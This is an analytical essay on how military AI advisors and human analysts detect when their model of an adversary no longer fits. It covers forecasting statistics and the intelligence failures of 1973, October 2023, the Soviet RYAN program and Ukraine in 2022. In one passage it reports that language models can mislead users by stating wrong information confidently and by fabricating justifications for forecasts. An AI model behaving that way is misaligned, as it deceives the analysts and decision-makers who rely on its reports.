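# Detecting When an AI Advisor's Model of an Adversary No Longer Fits

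## Adversary models and how they stop fitting

Governments and armed forces try to anticipate what rival states and armed groups will do, and they increasingly use software to help. An AI advisor is a system that gives people forecasts, assessments or recommended actions and leaves the decision to them. Its advice about an opponent relies on an adversary model, which is the set of expectations about the opponent's behavior that an advisor or analyst uses. Nearly all of those expectations come from past evidence, such as how the opponent responded to earlier provocations or which of its threats it carried out.

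A model built from an adversary's past behavior works as long as the adversary keeps to roughly the same pattern. Statisticians call a period with a stable pattern a regime, and behavior that no longer follows the pattern behind the model is out of regime. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, lists the tendency of AI systems to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data among the main hazards of military decision-support software. In most fields such a shift is an accident, but an adversary can cause one on purpose and has good reason to hide it.

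If nobody notices that the model no longer fits, the result may be strategic surprise, in which an opponent takes a major action and the victim is unprepared because it had the wrong expectations. The attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023 are examples.

A fictional border dispute shows the problem. One state regularly patrols land that its neighbor also claims. The neighbor usually shadows the patrol and sends a protest note, but on 20 of the last 200 patrols it responded forcefully, by firing warning shots or detaining soldiers. The patrolling state's AI advisor therefore gives a forceful response a 10% chance on each patrol. The neighbor's government then decides to stop tolerating the patrols, but the advisor's next forecast is still 10%.

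### Three forms of adversary model

The border forecast could come from an explicit statistical model. The simplest is a count, 20 out of 200. A more elaborate one would adjust that figure for the season, the size of the patrol or the state of relations between the capitals. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, sort the available models for geopolitical events by what they produce. Some compute an instability score for a whole country, looking up to two years ahead. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. A third group uses satellite images and social media to estimate where something will happen, typically within a week or less. Users can at least ask which data went into any of these models and how much weight each variable received, though the answer gets harder to follow as developers stack one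 model on another.

A language model can produce the same 10% without anybody having written down a rule. The forecast rests on expectations about the neighbor that are implicit in the numerical settings fixed by training and in any documents the user supplies, so there is no coefficient to inspect. To find out what the system would forecast if the neighbor's president fell ill, a user has to ask it. Any explanation it gives is also generated text, which may or may not describe how it produced the forecast. CSET warns that language models can mislead users by stating wrong information confidently and by fabricating justifications.

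The oldest form of adversary model is the analyst's own set of assumptions, often unwritten. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) recounts how American analysts detected a Communist buildup in Vietnam before the Tet Offensive of 1968. They interpreted this evidence on the assumption that the enemy would not launch a major offensive during the Tet holiday, so the scale and timing of the attack still surprised them.

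In practice the forms mix, because an analyst chooses the data for the statistical model, writes the question for the language model and then interprets both answers. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts compare the outputs of several models that rest on different data and different views of how the world works. This is sensible, but it helps only if the models are in fact different. If they all assume that the neighbor wants a quiet border, their agreement adds very little evidence.

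### What advisors do in 2026

Much of the publicity about military AI concerns systems that find targets or combine data. The best known is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software platform for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Maven combines many data feeds on one map (179 at the American command for the Middle East in 2024), marks possible targets in images and ranks the weapons available to hit them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, likewise describes a program for data fusion and decision support. These tasks require a model of what a missile launcher looks like, but not of when its owner will decide to fire.

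Forecasting an opponent's choices is a separate task that several agencies are working on. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that the CIA has built a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Kallisti program in February 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2025) describes its goal as an "algorithmic theory of mind", software that simulates how an adversary sees its situation and predicts what the adversary will do. The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, includes a deterrence project named Grant, meant to replace "static postures and speculation" with pressure whose results planners can interpret.

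Planning and wargaming tools sit in between. Thunderforge combines language models with simulations and wargames to help staffs write operational plans (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One (2025) reported that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command first used AI tools of this kind in an exercise in April 2025 and intended to add Thunderforge in the next phase. The Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in a two-week wargame that ended in March 2026. Physics-based models helped settle the outcomes of moves, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. A wargame needs to predict both human interaction and outcomes that follow from physical laws, such as whether a missile can reach a ship. CSET points out that only the physical predictions rest on accurate models.

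The same language model may also do both kinds of work. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American commanders used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments and simulated battles as well as for identifying targets. CSIS quotes a former technology chief of Maven as saying that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in April that it had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He added that the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would not do the thinking for its analysts. That may be true, but a draft assessment of what a rival will do next already contains an adversary model, regardless of who signs the assessment.

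### Five ways a model stops fitting

The opponent's aims may change. Suppose the neighbor put up with patrols because it wanted a trade agreement, and the talks have now collapsed. Its leaders and army are the same, but it no longer has a reason for restraint. Outsiders cannot observe aims directly, so this kind of change is hard to see until the opponent acts on it. Writing about the Arab Spring, Langan Riekhof and Lin note that few regional experts expected the security services of Egypt and Tunisia to turn on governments that had held power for decades. An opponent can also become less dangerous than its record suggests. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and had repeatedly obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no evidence that the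 programs had continued.

New leaders are easier to notice, since governments usually announce them, but it is hard to know how much they matter. A model fitted to one president's decisions has no data on the successor's, and a chatbot that imitates a leader may be of little use once that leader is gone. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that advisers and dissenters inside a government also influence its decisions. A change among those people can alter policy even if the press doesn't report it.

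An opponent may also gain a new capability. Sometimes it has shown restraint only because it lacked the means to act. If the neighbor buys armed drones, it can harass a patrol without risking its own soldiers, and twenty years of caution by its infantry are weak evidence of how it will use them. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 suddenly changed the threat to the United States. American officials already knew the missiles existed but, in Langan Riekhof and Lin's account, were surprised that Moscow dared to put them there. Existing equipment can also be put to a new use. Forces in Ukraine used cheap quadcopters, designed for hobbyists and photographers, to spot for artillery.

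Sometimes the patrolling state prompts the change in its neighbor's behavior by doubling the size of its patrols or moving their route closer to a village. The neighbor may have followed one rule all along ("use force if they come near the village"), but the forecast fails because the 10% figure came from patrols under different conditions. Over a longer period, an opponent also learns. Ukraine's resistance in 2022 surprised most outside observers, who had overlooked its preparations since Russia's first invasion in 2014. Forecasts based on the first war were out of date because Ukraine had changed in response to it. Programs such as Kallisti face a version of this problem. They aim to find actions that will deter or induce an adversary, and each success makes the adversary's past behavior a poorer guide to its future behavior.

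Deception differs from all of these because the record may show no break. The neighbor keeps up its routine of shadowing and protest notes so that the other side will go on expecting it, and the model still fits the data even though it no longer fits the opponent. Russia, for example, made its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like training exercises. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an essay for the U.S. Army War College's online journal, warns that predictive tools can still be deceived and miss rare surprises. Armed forces are trying to exploit the same weakness in others. Through its *DISCORD* program, which opened in May 2026, DARPA seeks software that generates varied tactics so that commanders can act in ways adversaries cannot "poison, stymie, or accurately predict".

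Routine activity can make observers less alert even when nobody intends to deceive them, because each exercise that ends without escalation adds to a record of exercises that ended the same way. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) uses the example of the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024 to argue that machine-speed warnings must not come faster than people can understand what they mean.

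These changes often happen together, as when a new leader brings new aims, but telling them apart still matters because they require different repairs. If the neighbor is reacting to larger patrols, an analyst can add patrol size to the model and keep most of the old data. If the neighbor has decided to take the land, the analyst may have to discard most of the old data. If the neighbor is staging its routine to deceive observers, adding more data of the same kind will make the problem worse.

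### One miss, and a run of misses

A single missed forecast does not show that a model has stopped fitting. If a 10% forecast is sound, the neighbor will still respond forcefully to one patrol in ten on average, and the chance of at least one forceful response in any five patrols is 41%. CSET calls the uncertainty in questions such as "What will the enemy do?" irreducible. A quiet week does not show that the model still fits, either. If the true chance had risen to 30%, five patrols in a row would still pass without force about 17% of the time.

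The first check on a set of forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In the border case, if each of 100 patrols is given a 10% chance of a forceful response, about ten should meet one. But good calibration over a long period can hide a change in the adversary's behavior. Suppose the neighbor responded with force to 2 of the first 80 patrols and 8 of the last 20. The total of ten matches the forecast, even though the rate rose from 2.5% to 40%.

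The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A forecast that gave 100% to the right outcome scores zero, and lower probabilities give increasingly negative scores. Using natural logarithms, a 10% forecast of force scores −0.11 when the patrol is quiet and −2.30 when the neighbor uses force. If force follows one patrol in ten, a forecaster who always gives 10% averages about −0.33, one who always gives 50% averages −0.69, and one who always gives 1% to look decisive averages −0.47. Giving the honest figure therefore produces the best average in the long run. An occasional −2.30 is expected even when the model is right, but a persistent fall in the average score is a reason to re-examine the model.

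Scores compare forecasts, but analysts can also compare explanations by using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If the rival explanation is that the neighbor has a new policy and now uses force against 50% of patrols instead of 10%, one forceful response is five times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. A patrol that meets no force favors the old policy, with a ratio of about 0.56. A ratio of five is worth noting, but it proves little if analysts had no prior reason to suspect a new policy.

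Three forceful responses in five patrols are another matter. If the 10% model is right and each patrol is independent of the others, the chance of three or more is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. The likelihood ratio for exactly three in five, in favor of the new policy, is 5³ × 0.56², or roughly 39. It is easy to misread the 0.9%. It is the probability of such a run if the model is right, and it is not the probability that the model is right given the run. It also depends on independence. If one angry incident tends to provoke the next, clusters of three will be more common than the formula implies, even with no lasting change of policy.

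The larger mistake is choosing the run after seeing it. The 0.9% applies only to five patrols picked out beforehand. A run found by searching looks the same but had more chances to appear. Suppose an analyst looks back over 50 patrols and calculates how unlikely the worst stretch of five was. There are 46 such stretches in 50 patrols, and the chance that at least one of them contains three or more forceful responses is about 18%, even if nothing has changed. An analyst who watches five separate borders in this way, each with a sound 10% model, has about a 63% chance of finding such a run on at least one of them.

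One remedy is to fix the rule in advance. For example, the patrolling state could review its patrols in consecutive blocks of five and raise an alarm whenever a block contains three or more forceful responses. This rule produces a false alarm, meaning an alarm when the neighbor's pattern has not changed, in about 0.9% of blocks, or roughly once in 580 patrols. If the rate of force jumps to 50% at the start of a block, the detection delay, which is the time or number of observations between a real change and the alarm, averages ten patrols. Lowering the threshold to two responses cuts the average delay to about six patrols, but then 8% of blocks raise a false alarm, about one every 60 patrols. Because no threshold improves both measures, the choice depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and on what the neighbor might do during the extra four patrols.

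### What the SCSP and CETaS study concluded

The border case has 200 comparable events to forecast from, but real strategic warning seldom has anywhere near that many. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote an April 2025 study for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organization, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. After reviewing three years of literature and interviewing officials, academics and companies in both countries, they concluded that no existing AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, or forecast their consequences, with high accuracy.

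The study cites some apparent successes. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the American military's Raven Sentry system predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But correct warnings do not show that a system is reliable unless we also know how many of its warnings were false. Other forecasts are accurate but useless because most policymakers could have made them unaided. The study's example is a model that rates Denmark stable and Niger unstable two years ahead.

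Two obstacles stood out. The first is that data is scarce, because wars and coups are rare and governments have recorded them unsystematically. Most collections hold dozens of cases, or hundreds at best. Weather forecasters have an easier time because even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which they know a great deal about. The second obstacle is that individual decision-makers may act impulsively or opportunistically, and their intentions are hard to work out even from good secret intelligence. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out.

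The study found more promise in two narrower uses. AI could track the risk indicators for conflict more accurately by drawing on more data, and it could quickly lay out the possible consequences after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services normally neglect. The study compares this to knowing where the dry wood lies and how a fire would spread, but not when someone will strike the match. Some interviewees went further and said that analysts should tell policymakers when the strategic landscape has changed, which is close to asking for a detector of regime change. They said this matters more than the time and place of a particular event.

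The rest of the program fits that request less well. The study calls for data on tens of thousands of conflicts and crises, from which researchers would derive a "standard model of conflict". More cases would help with patterns that persist, but much less with an opponent who has just abandoned one. The study acknowledges that current systems tend to "fight the last war" on which developers trained them, and it proposes keeping human experts involved and retraining the models continually. It adds that at an intermediate stage the models need not be accurate so long as they provoke thought. That is a low standard for a warning system, and it gives users no way to tell when a model is out of date.

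The findings rest on interviews and a literature review, and the technology has advanced a long way since, as Balakrishnan and colleagues expected. Better software does not by itself remove either obstacle, because it creates no additional wars to learn from and does not reveal what a leader is thinking. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which put questions to language models as the Iran war unfolded, found strong strategic reasoning but weaker reliability in politically ambiguous situations with many actors. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest in their 2025 study testing a model by asking whether it could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks from what analysts knew at the time, but a language model trained on history books already has the answer. The 2026 paper avoided this problem by questioning the models while the war was still under way.

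## What past surprises reveal about missed change

Past surprises show in detail what people do when their model of an opponent stops fitting. For each case, we can ask what officials believed about the opponent, why that belief had once been reasonable, which observations contradicted it, and how officials explained those observations away. The attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023 are the fullest examples. A Soviet warning program of the early 1980s illustrates the opposite mistake of seeing signs of an attack that nobody is planning. American intelligence predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but underestimated how well Ukraine would resist.

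### Egypt's attack in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had been relying on a model of its adversaries so familiar inside the service that people called it "the concept". In this model, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and missiles that could threaten Israeli cities, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

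This inference was sound when analysts first drew it. Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967 and bombed deep inside the country in 1970, so Egyptian commanders had good reason to fear another war without a way to counter Israeli air power. Israel also had excellent secret reporting that Egypt's leaders reasoned this way, some of it from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser.

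Egypt's aims changed in October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his generals that they would fight with the weapons they had and replaced the war minister, who had objected. Egypt would cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip of the far bank and stay under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. Even a small success would force the great powers to reopen negotiations over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Holding a few miles of Sinai did not require the long-range bombers that Egypt would have needed to reconquer all of it.

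The concept tied war to something Israel could observe, the delivery of certain weapons, so it looked like a well-run warning system. Deliveries served as an indicator, an observable event chosen in advance because it is more likely under one explanation than another. But they could warn only of the kind of war Egypt had stopped planning, so an analyst who faithfully tracked aircraft deliveries would have been reassured until the afternoon of the attack.

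But by the first days of October, the Egyptian army had massed along the canal with bridging equipment. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person that Syrian forces were in position to attack. On the night of October 4, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. Analysts thought that Egypt was holding its annual exercise and that Syria feared an Israeli strike after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September. Nobody had a good explanation for the Soviet flights. On October 5, military intelligence circulated a paper acknowledging that the Egyptian deployment looked like preparation for an attack. But the analysts trusted the concept over the aerial photographs and still rated war improbable, on the ground that Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed.

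Egypt's repeated exercises made its preparations for the October 1973 war much harder to recognize. Egypt had called up reservists about 20 times that year and sent them home each time. If a call-up comes before every exercise as well as before a war, its likelihood ratio is close to one and an observer learns almost nothing from it. Sadat's planners understood this and used the exercise as cover. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers in the week before the war arguing that the exercise might be camouflage, but his superior did not forward them.

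An earlier alarm had also weakened the position of those inclined to worry. In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports of a coming Egyptian attack, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered expensive preparations. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, called war unlikely, and no war came, so by October he had a record of being right. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt ever meant to attack that spring, so the absence of war was weaker evidence for the concept than it seemed. Israeli leaders were also wary of a second false alarm. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that they hesitated to mobilize because it would hurt the economy and might itself push Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

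Zeira also could have checked, because military intelligence had "special means" of collection inside Egypt. Ilnai (2026) recounts in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* that Zeira refused to activate them for fear that the Egyptians would find them. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry after the war, called it a serious professional failure not to use a vital source when it was needed most. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that Zeira's superiors believed the devices were on and were reassured by hearing nothing, which would have been evidence of calm only if the devices were working.

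Still, Milshtein (2026) notes in *50 years and one day* that Israel's leaders were urgently discussing a possible attack on the eve of the 1973 war. A last-minute warning from Marwan persuaded them to begin mobilizing on the morning of October 6, a few hours before the attack.

### Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023

Fifty years and a day later, several thousand fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel in more than 100 places, behind a barrage of over 4,000 rockets. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

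According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, Israel's model of Hamas centered on the beliefs that Hamas did not dare to attack and that it lacked the means for a large attack anyway. The military's own inquiry, described in The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, adds a third belief, that intelligence would give early warning if Hamas ever changed its mind. This belief was supposed to protect Israel if either of the others was wrong, but the warning would have to come from the same organizations that held the other two.

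*Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* describes the Israeli assumption that Hamas had changed its objectives and now wanted mainly to govern. This assumption was based on real evidence. Hamas stayed out of the fighting when Israel struck Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, had told an interviewer in 2018 that a new war was in nobody's interest. Qatari money and permits to work in Israel had improved life in Gaza, and an attack would put both at risk.

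It is less clear when this model stopped fitting, or whether it ever fit. *Bringing Politics Back In* places the change in Sinwar's views around 2021. According to the German broadcaster DW, the military's inquiry found that Hamas began discussing a large attack after the Gaza war of 2014 and developed a plan once Sinwar took over in 2017. Both accounts may be true, since Hamas could have planned for a war before deciding to start one. But if the inquiry's account is closer to the truth, there was no break in Hamas's behavior to detect, because its years of restraint were as consistent with not being ready for war as with having given up on it.

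#### The captured plan and the training

Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall", in the spring of 2022. The later version included a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns on the border fence, and gunmen arriving on paragliders and motorcycles. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed it regarded it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, but Hamas had over 60 attack routes.

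That reading was defensible in itself, because armed groups draw up many plans they cannot carry out. But some of the officers who reviewed the detailed version of the plan did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on it for years. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said he first heard of the plan after the war had begun.

Training is better evidence than a document because it takes time and resources, and a group that is only daydreaming has little reason to rehearse the details. In the months before the attack, young women soldiers who watched the border on cameras reported that Hamas was flying drones close to the fence almost daily and had built an exact replica of an Israeli observation post to practice on. On September 19, the Gaza Division circulated a report on Hamas units rehearsing raids and hostage-taking. A sergeant in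 Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, compared the exercises with Jericho Wall and wrote that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*).

Accounts differ on how many people saw the danger. Hanauer and Connell write that many working-level analysts and border sentries judged the threat correctly and that their leaders ignored them. Bar-Joseph, whom Milshtein interviewed, contrasts 1973, when many people in military intelligence warned of war, with 2023, when most of the directorate was wrong. Later testimony mostly supports Bar-Joseph. Ynetnews reports that only two or three junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan,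 and that even the "red teams" set up to challenge the military's assumptions largely endorsed them at the end of September. The difference matters because a better channel for dissent would help if many analysts disagreed with their superiors but would do little if nearly all of them agreed.

Confidence in the model also led officers to collect less evidence that might have contradicted it. They thought an invasion so unlikely that they stopped collecting information on the intentions of Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders and moved people to the rocket threat. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, three junior staff remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. The study blames politics for much of the failure. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government wanted a quiet Gaza so that it could concentrate on the West Bank, so it had no incentive to ask how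 intelligence knew that Hamas would not attack. This is plausible, though it is hard to prove that other leaders would have asked.

#### An alarm in September

Two weeks before the attack, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited raid so likely that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused but sent extra infantry to the border and alerted the air force. No raid came, and *Bringing Politics Back In* reports that confidence in deterrence grew. One officer explained that Sinwar had seen the preparations and "decided to wait".

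The officer may have been right, but Hamas could have decided to wait without giving up its plan. It would have stayed quiet that week whether it feared war or was looking for a day with fewer soldiers on the border. The military later learned that the group had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the preceding two years, around the spring holidays. The quiet in September was weak evidence of Hamas's intentions, yet officers counted it as support for their model, much as Zeira's colleagues had after the spring of 1973.

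#### The last night

From the evening of October 5, phones in Gaza began connecting with Israeli SIM cards, which would work across the border. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, later counted 45, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Other accounts give hundreds, and the Lebanese newspaper L'Orient Today quotes an official denial that there were a thousand. Agents dismissed the activations because there had been a similar number at the same time the year before. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence officials spent the evening of October 6 reassuring commanders that this had happened many times.

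Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that intelligence officials found a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that something similar had happened before. The signs included suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. At midnight a group of senior officers agreed by telephone that Hamas was holding an exercise. Shortly after 3 a.m. Shin Bet told other security bodies that the signs could point to an offensive, but after a further consultation, officials concluded that they pointed to an exercise or, at worst, a small kidnapping raid.

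Explaining the signs one at a time loses information. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major attack on any given night was 1 in 1,000, and that each sign was twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. A single sign raises the chance to 0.2%, which is easy to ignore. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 32, which raises the chance to about 3%. The true figure would be lower, because an exercise also produces several such signs at once. An exercise would remain the most likely explanation in either case, but even a 3% chance of invasion is reason enough to wake the garrison. Officers who asked only which explanation was most likely had no reason to consider that chance.

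Halevi doubted the reassurance that this was routine. Ilnai reports that around 3:20 a.m. the chief of staff wrote at home, "Do not think this is nothing." He then listed his fears, including a landing on Zikim Beach and an infiltration through a tunnel that the army already knew about. The list did not include a mass invasion, the one scenario for which Israel had the enemy's plan. Every threat on it was small, and so were the orders that followed: another drone, a force for the beach and another for the tunnel.

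Secrecy also limited the response. Commanders kept preparations quiet so that Hamas would not realize Israel could see the SIM cards. The military's inquiry later concluded that it could have raised readiness without endangering its sources. In another parallel with 1973, a Unit 8200 collection system broke down at 11 p.m. and came back only at 5 a.m. *Bringing Politics Back In* reports that the unit's commander claimed to have reported the fault but that senior leaders did not receive the message. They therefore gave weight to the lack of confirming intelligence during hours when part of the system could not have supplied any.

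The Gaza border was unusually calm on Friday, October 6, 2023, the day before Hamas attacked Israel. Hamas had organized riots along the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, but that day a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report. Some commanders took the chance to go home. A sudden stop in violence is as much a departure from a pattern as a sudden increase, but people who are looking for violence tend to welcome the calm.

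#### Sensors, and the claim about a predictive AI

Strong evidence shows that Israel relied heavily on technology along the border. The fence cost more than a billion dollars and carried cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns. Hamas used cheap drones to disable the towers that transmitted the camera signals, so soldiers in the control rooms could not see bulldozers breaking through. The military's inquiry found that engineers had designed the fence to handle riots and slow down small groups, not to stop a large invasion. Commanders had still thinned out the troops behind it. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, the retired general who led the review of Jericho Wall, also blames reliance on technology.

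The published findings on the October 7 attack describe officers who misjudged Hamas, sensors that stopped working and a collection system that broke down. They do not identify an algorithm that wrongly forecast Hamas's decision, so some commentators' claim that a predictive AI system failed to foresee the attack is unproven. The type of failure matters because backup transmitters can restore a camera feed but cannot correct a mistaken belief about what the enemy wants. October 7 is good evidence about people's models of an adversary and their overconfidence in equipment, but not about the accuracy of AI forecasts.

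Most of what is public about the October 7 attack comes from organizations that investigated themselves. The most comprehensive military review, by a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, covered 25 earlier inquiries, the journalist Lappin reported. It listed failures to understand Hamas and to engage with Jericho Wall among the main causes. Numa's panel had no mandate to examine politicians. Three years after the attack there was still no state commission of inquiry, and Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that critics fear evidence will be lost and testimony confused because of the delay.

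### RYAN and the opposite error

A warning service could respond to such disasters by treating every suspicious sign as serious. The Soviet Union tried something close to this. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence program to detect preparations for an American nuclear first strike. The program became known as RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack.

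Soviet leaders in 1981 had reason to worry about a surprise attack. They had lived through the German invasion of June 1941, which surprised the country after Stalin dismissed a long series of warnings. The United States was about to place missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and President Ronald Reagan was openly hostile in how he spoke about the Soviet Union. But RYAN's instructions almost presupposed that preparations for an attack were under way, and officers abroad were told to find them.

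The program used a computer model as well as human observers. The fullest American account is a review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in February 1990 and the US government declassified in 2015. It describes a KGB model that combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors into a single measure of Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet experts considered a score of 60 safe and 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

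This score measured relative power, and its designers assumed that a lower score meant an American attack was more likely. If the Soviet economy stagnated, the score would fall and the danger would appear to grow even if nobody in Washington had changed any plans. Adding more factors could not correct this, because the error was in how the designers interpreted the score.

The human side of RYAN had a different weakness, because its collectors passed on each ambiguous sign as a possible threat. Moscow told its officers in London to watch for blood drives, unusual numbers of official cars, and lights on at night in government buildings. All of these might precede a war, but they also occur in peacetime, and the instructions gave little sense of how often. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that colleagues reported alarming signs they did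 not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters then read the reports as confirmation. Israeli officers in 2023 made the opposite mistake and explained away each ambiguous sign as routine.

The danger seemed greatest in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces took unusual precautions, including raising the alert of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising the American alert in response. The 1990 review called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

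Whether the Soviet warning system RYAN nearly started a nuclear war is disputed. American intelligence estimates in 1984 held that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack, and some historians who have since worked in Eastern European archives think the crisis has been exaggerated. It is also not known how much attention Soviet leaders paid to the computer's score. Still, RYAN shows how a warning system can be set up so that almost anything counts as confirmation, and among nuclear powers a false alarm can have far worse consequences than a wasted mobilization.

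### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

American intelligence had to avoid both errors in the winter of 2021–22. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced their withdrawal, so observers had a recent false alarm in mind when the troops returned in the autumn and Moscow again spoke of exercises. The United States nevertheless warned for months that Putin could invade. Ikani counts this as a warning success because the warnings matched later events in great detail and the Biden administration fully accepted them.

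The Americans had secret intelligence about Russian plans, which probably mattered more than any analytic method. But some of what they made public also shows that an indicator's value depends on how often it appears when nothing is wrong. In January 2022 American officials told reporters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. An exercise needs tanks as much as a war does, but stored blood spoils within weeks and is mainly useful to an army that expects casualties. Blood had also been on RYAN's list, but it meant little there because civilian hospitals in London need donors every week.

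France and Germany had access to American warnings and were not convinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Both governments thought that Putin was using the troops to extract concessions, and the spring of 2021 seemed to support that view. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and so thought Russia would choose another option. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin's estimate matched theirs. Another reason for the disbelief in Paris and Berlin, according to Ikani, was that the United States had made false claims about Iraqi weapons two decades earlier and had been surprised by the fall of Kabul in August 2021.

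The American agencies that correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine underestimated Ukraine's ability to resist it. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had reason to, because Ukraine had lost Crimea in 2014 almost without a fight and its army was much smaller than Russia's. But there was also readily available evidence that Ukraine could resist, including its troops' Western training and years of combat in the east. Scott Berrier, who led the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because they seemed less ready than they should have been, and called this a bad assessment.

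An advisor that forecasts one side's decision well may still misjudge the other side's response. In the border dispute, it might correctly predict that the neighbor will detain a patrol but be badly wrong about what the villagers, the neighbor's allies or the patrolling state's own soldiers will do next. An impressive prediction gives users reason to trust the system more on similar questions, but they need to ask whether the next question is similar.

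### What a collection of surprises cannot show

Apart from RYAN, all these cases are famous because an attack took place, so they are a poor guide to how reliable any warning sign is. Historians can establish that Hamas activated SIM cards before October 7, but the value of that sign depends equally on the nights when Hamas activated SIM cards and did not attack, which few people write about.

In the border case, a historian who studies only the 20 patrols that met force cannot tell how well an indicator predicts force, because that also depends on how often it appeared before quiet patrols. Suppose the neighbor had moved reinforcements forward before 18 of the 20. If reinforcements also arrived before 90 of the 180 quiet patrols, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8, and force follows reinforcements 17% of the time instead of the usual 10%. If they arrived before only 9 of the quiet patrols,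 the ratio is 18 and force follows two times in three. In a real example, Egypt called up troops about 20 times in 1973, and one of those call-ups led to war.

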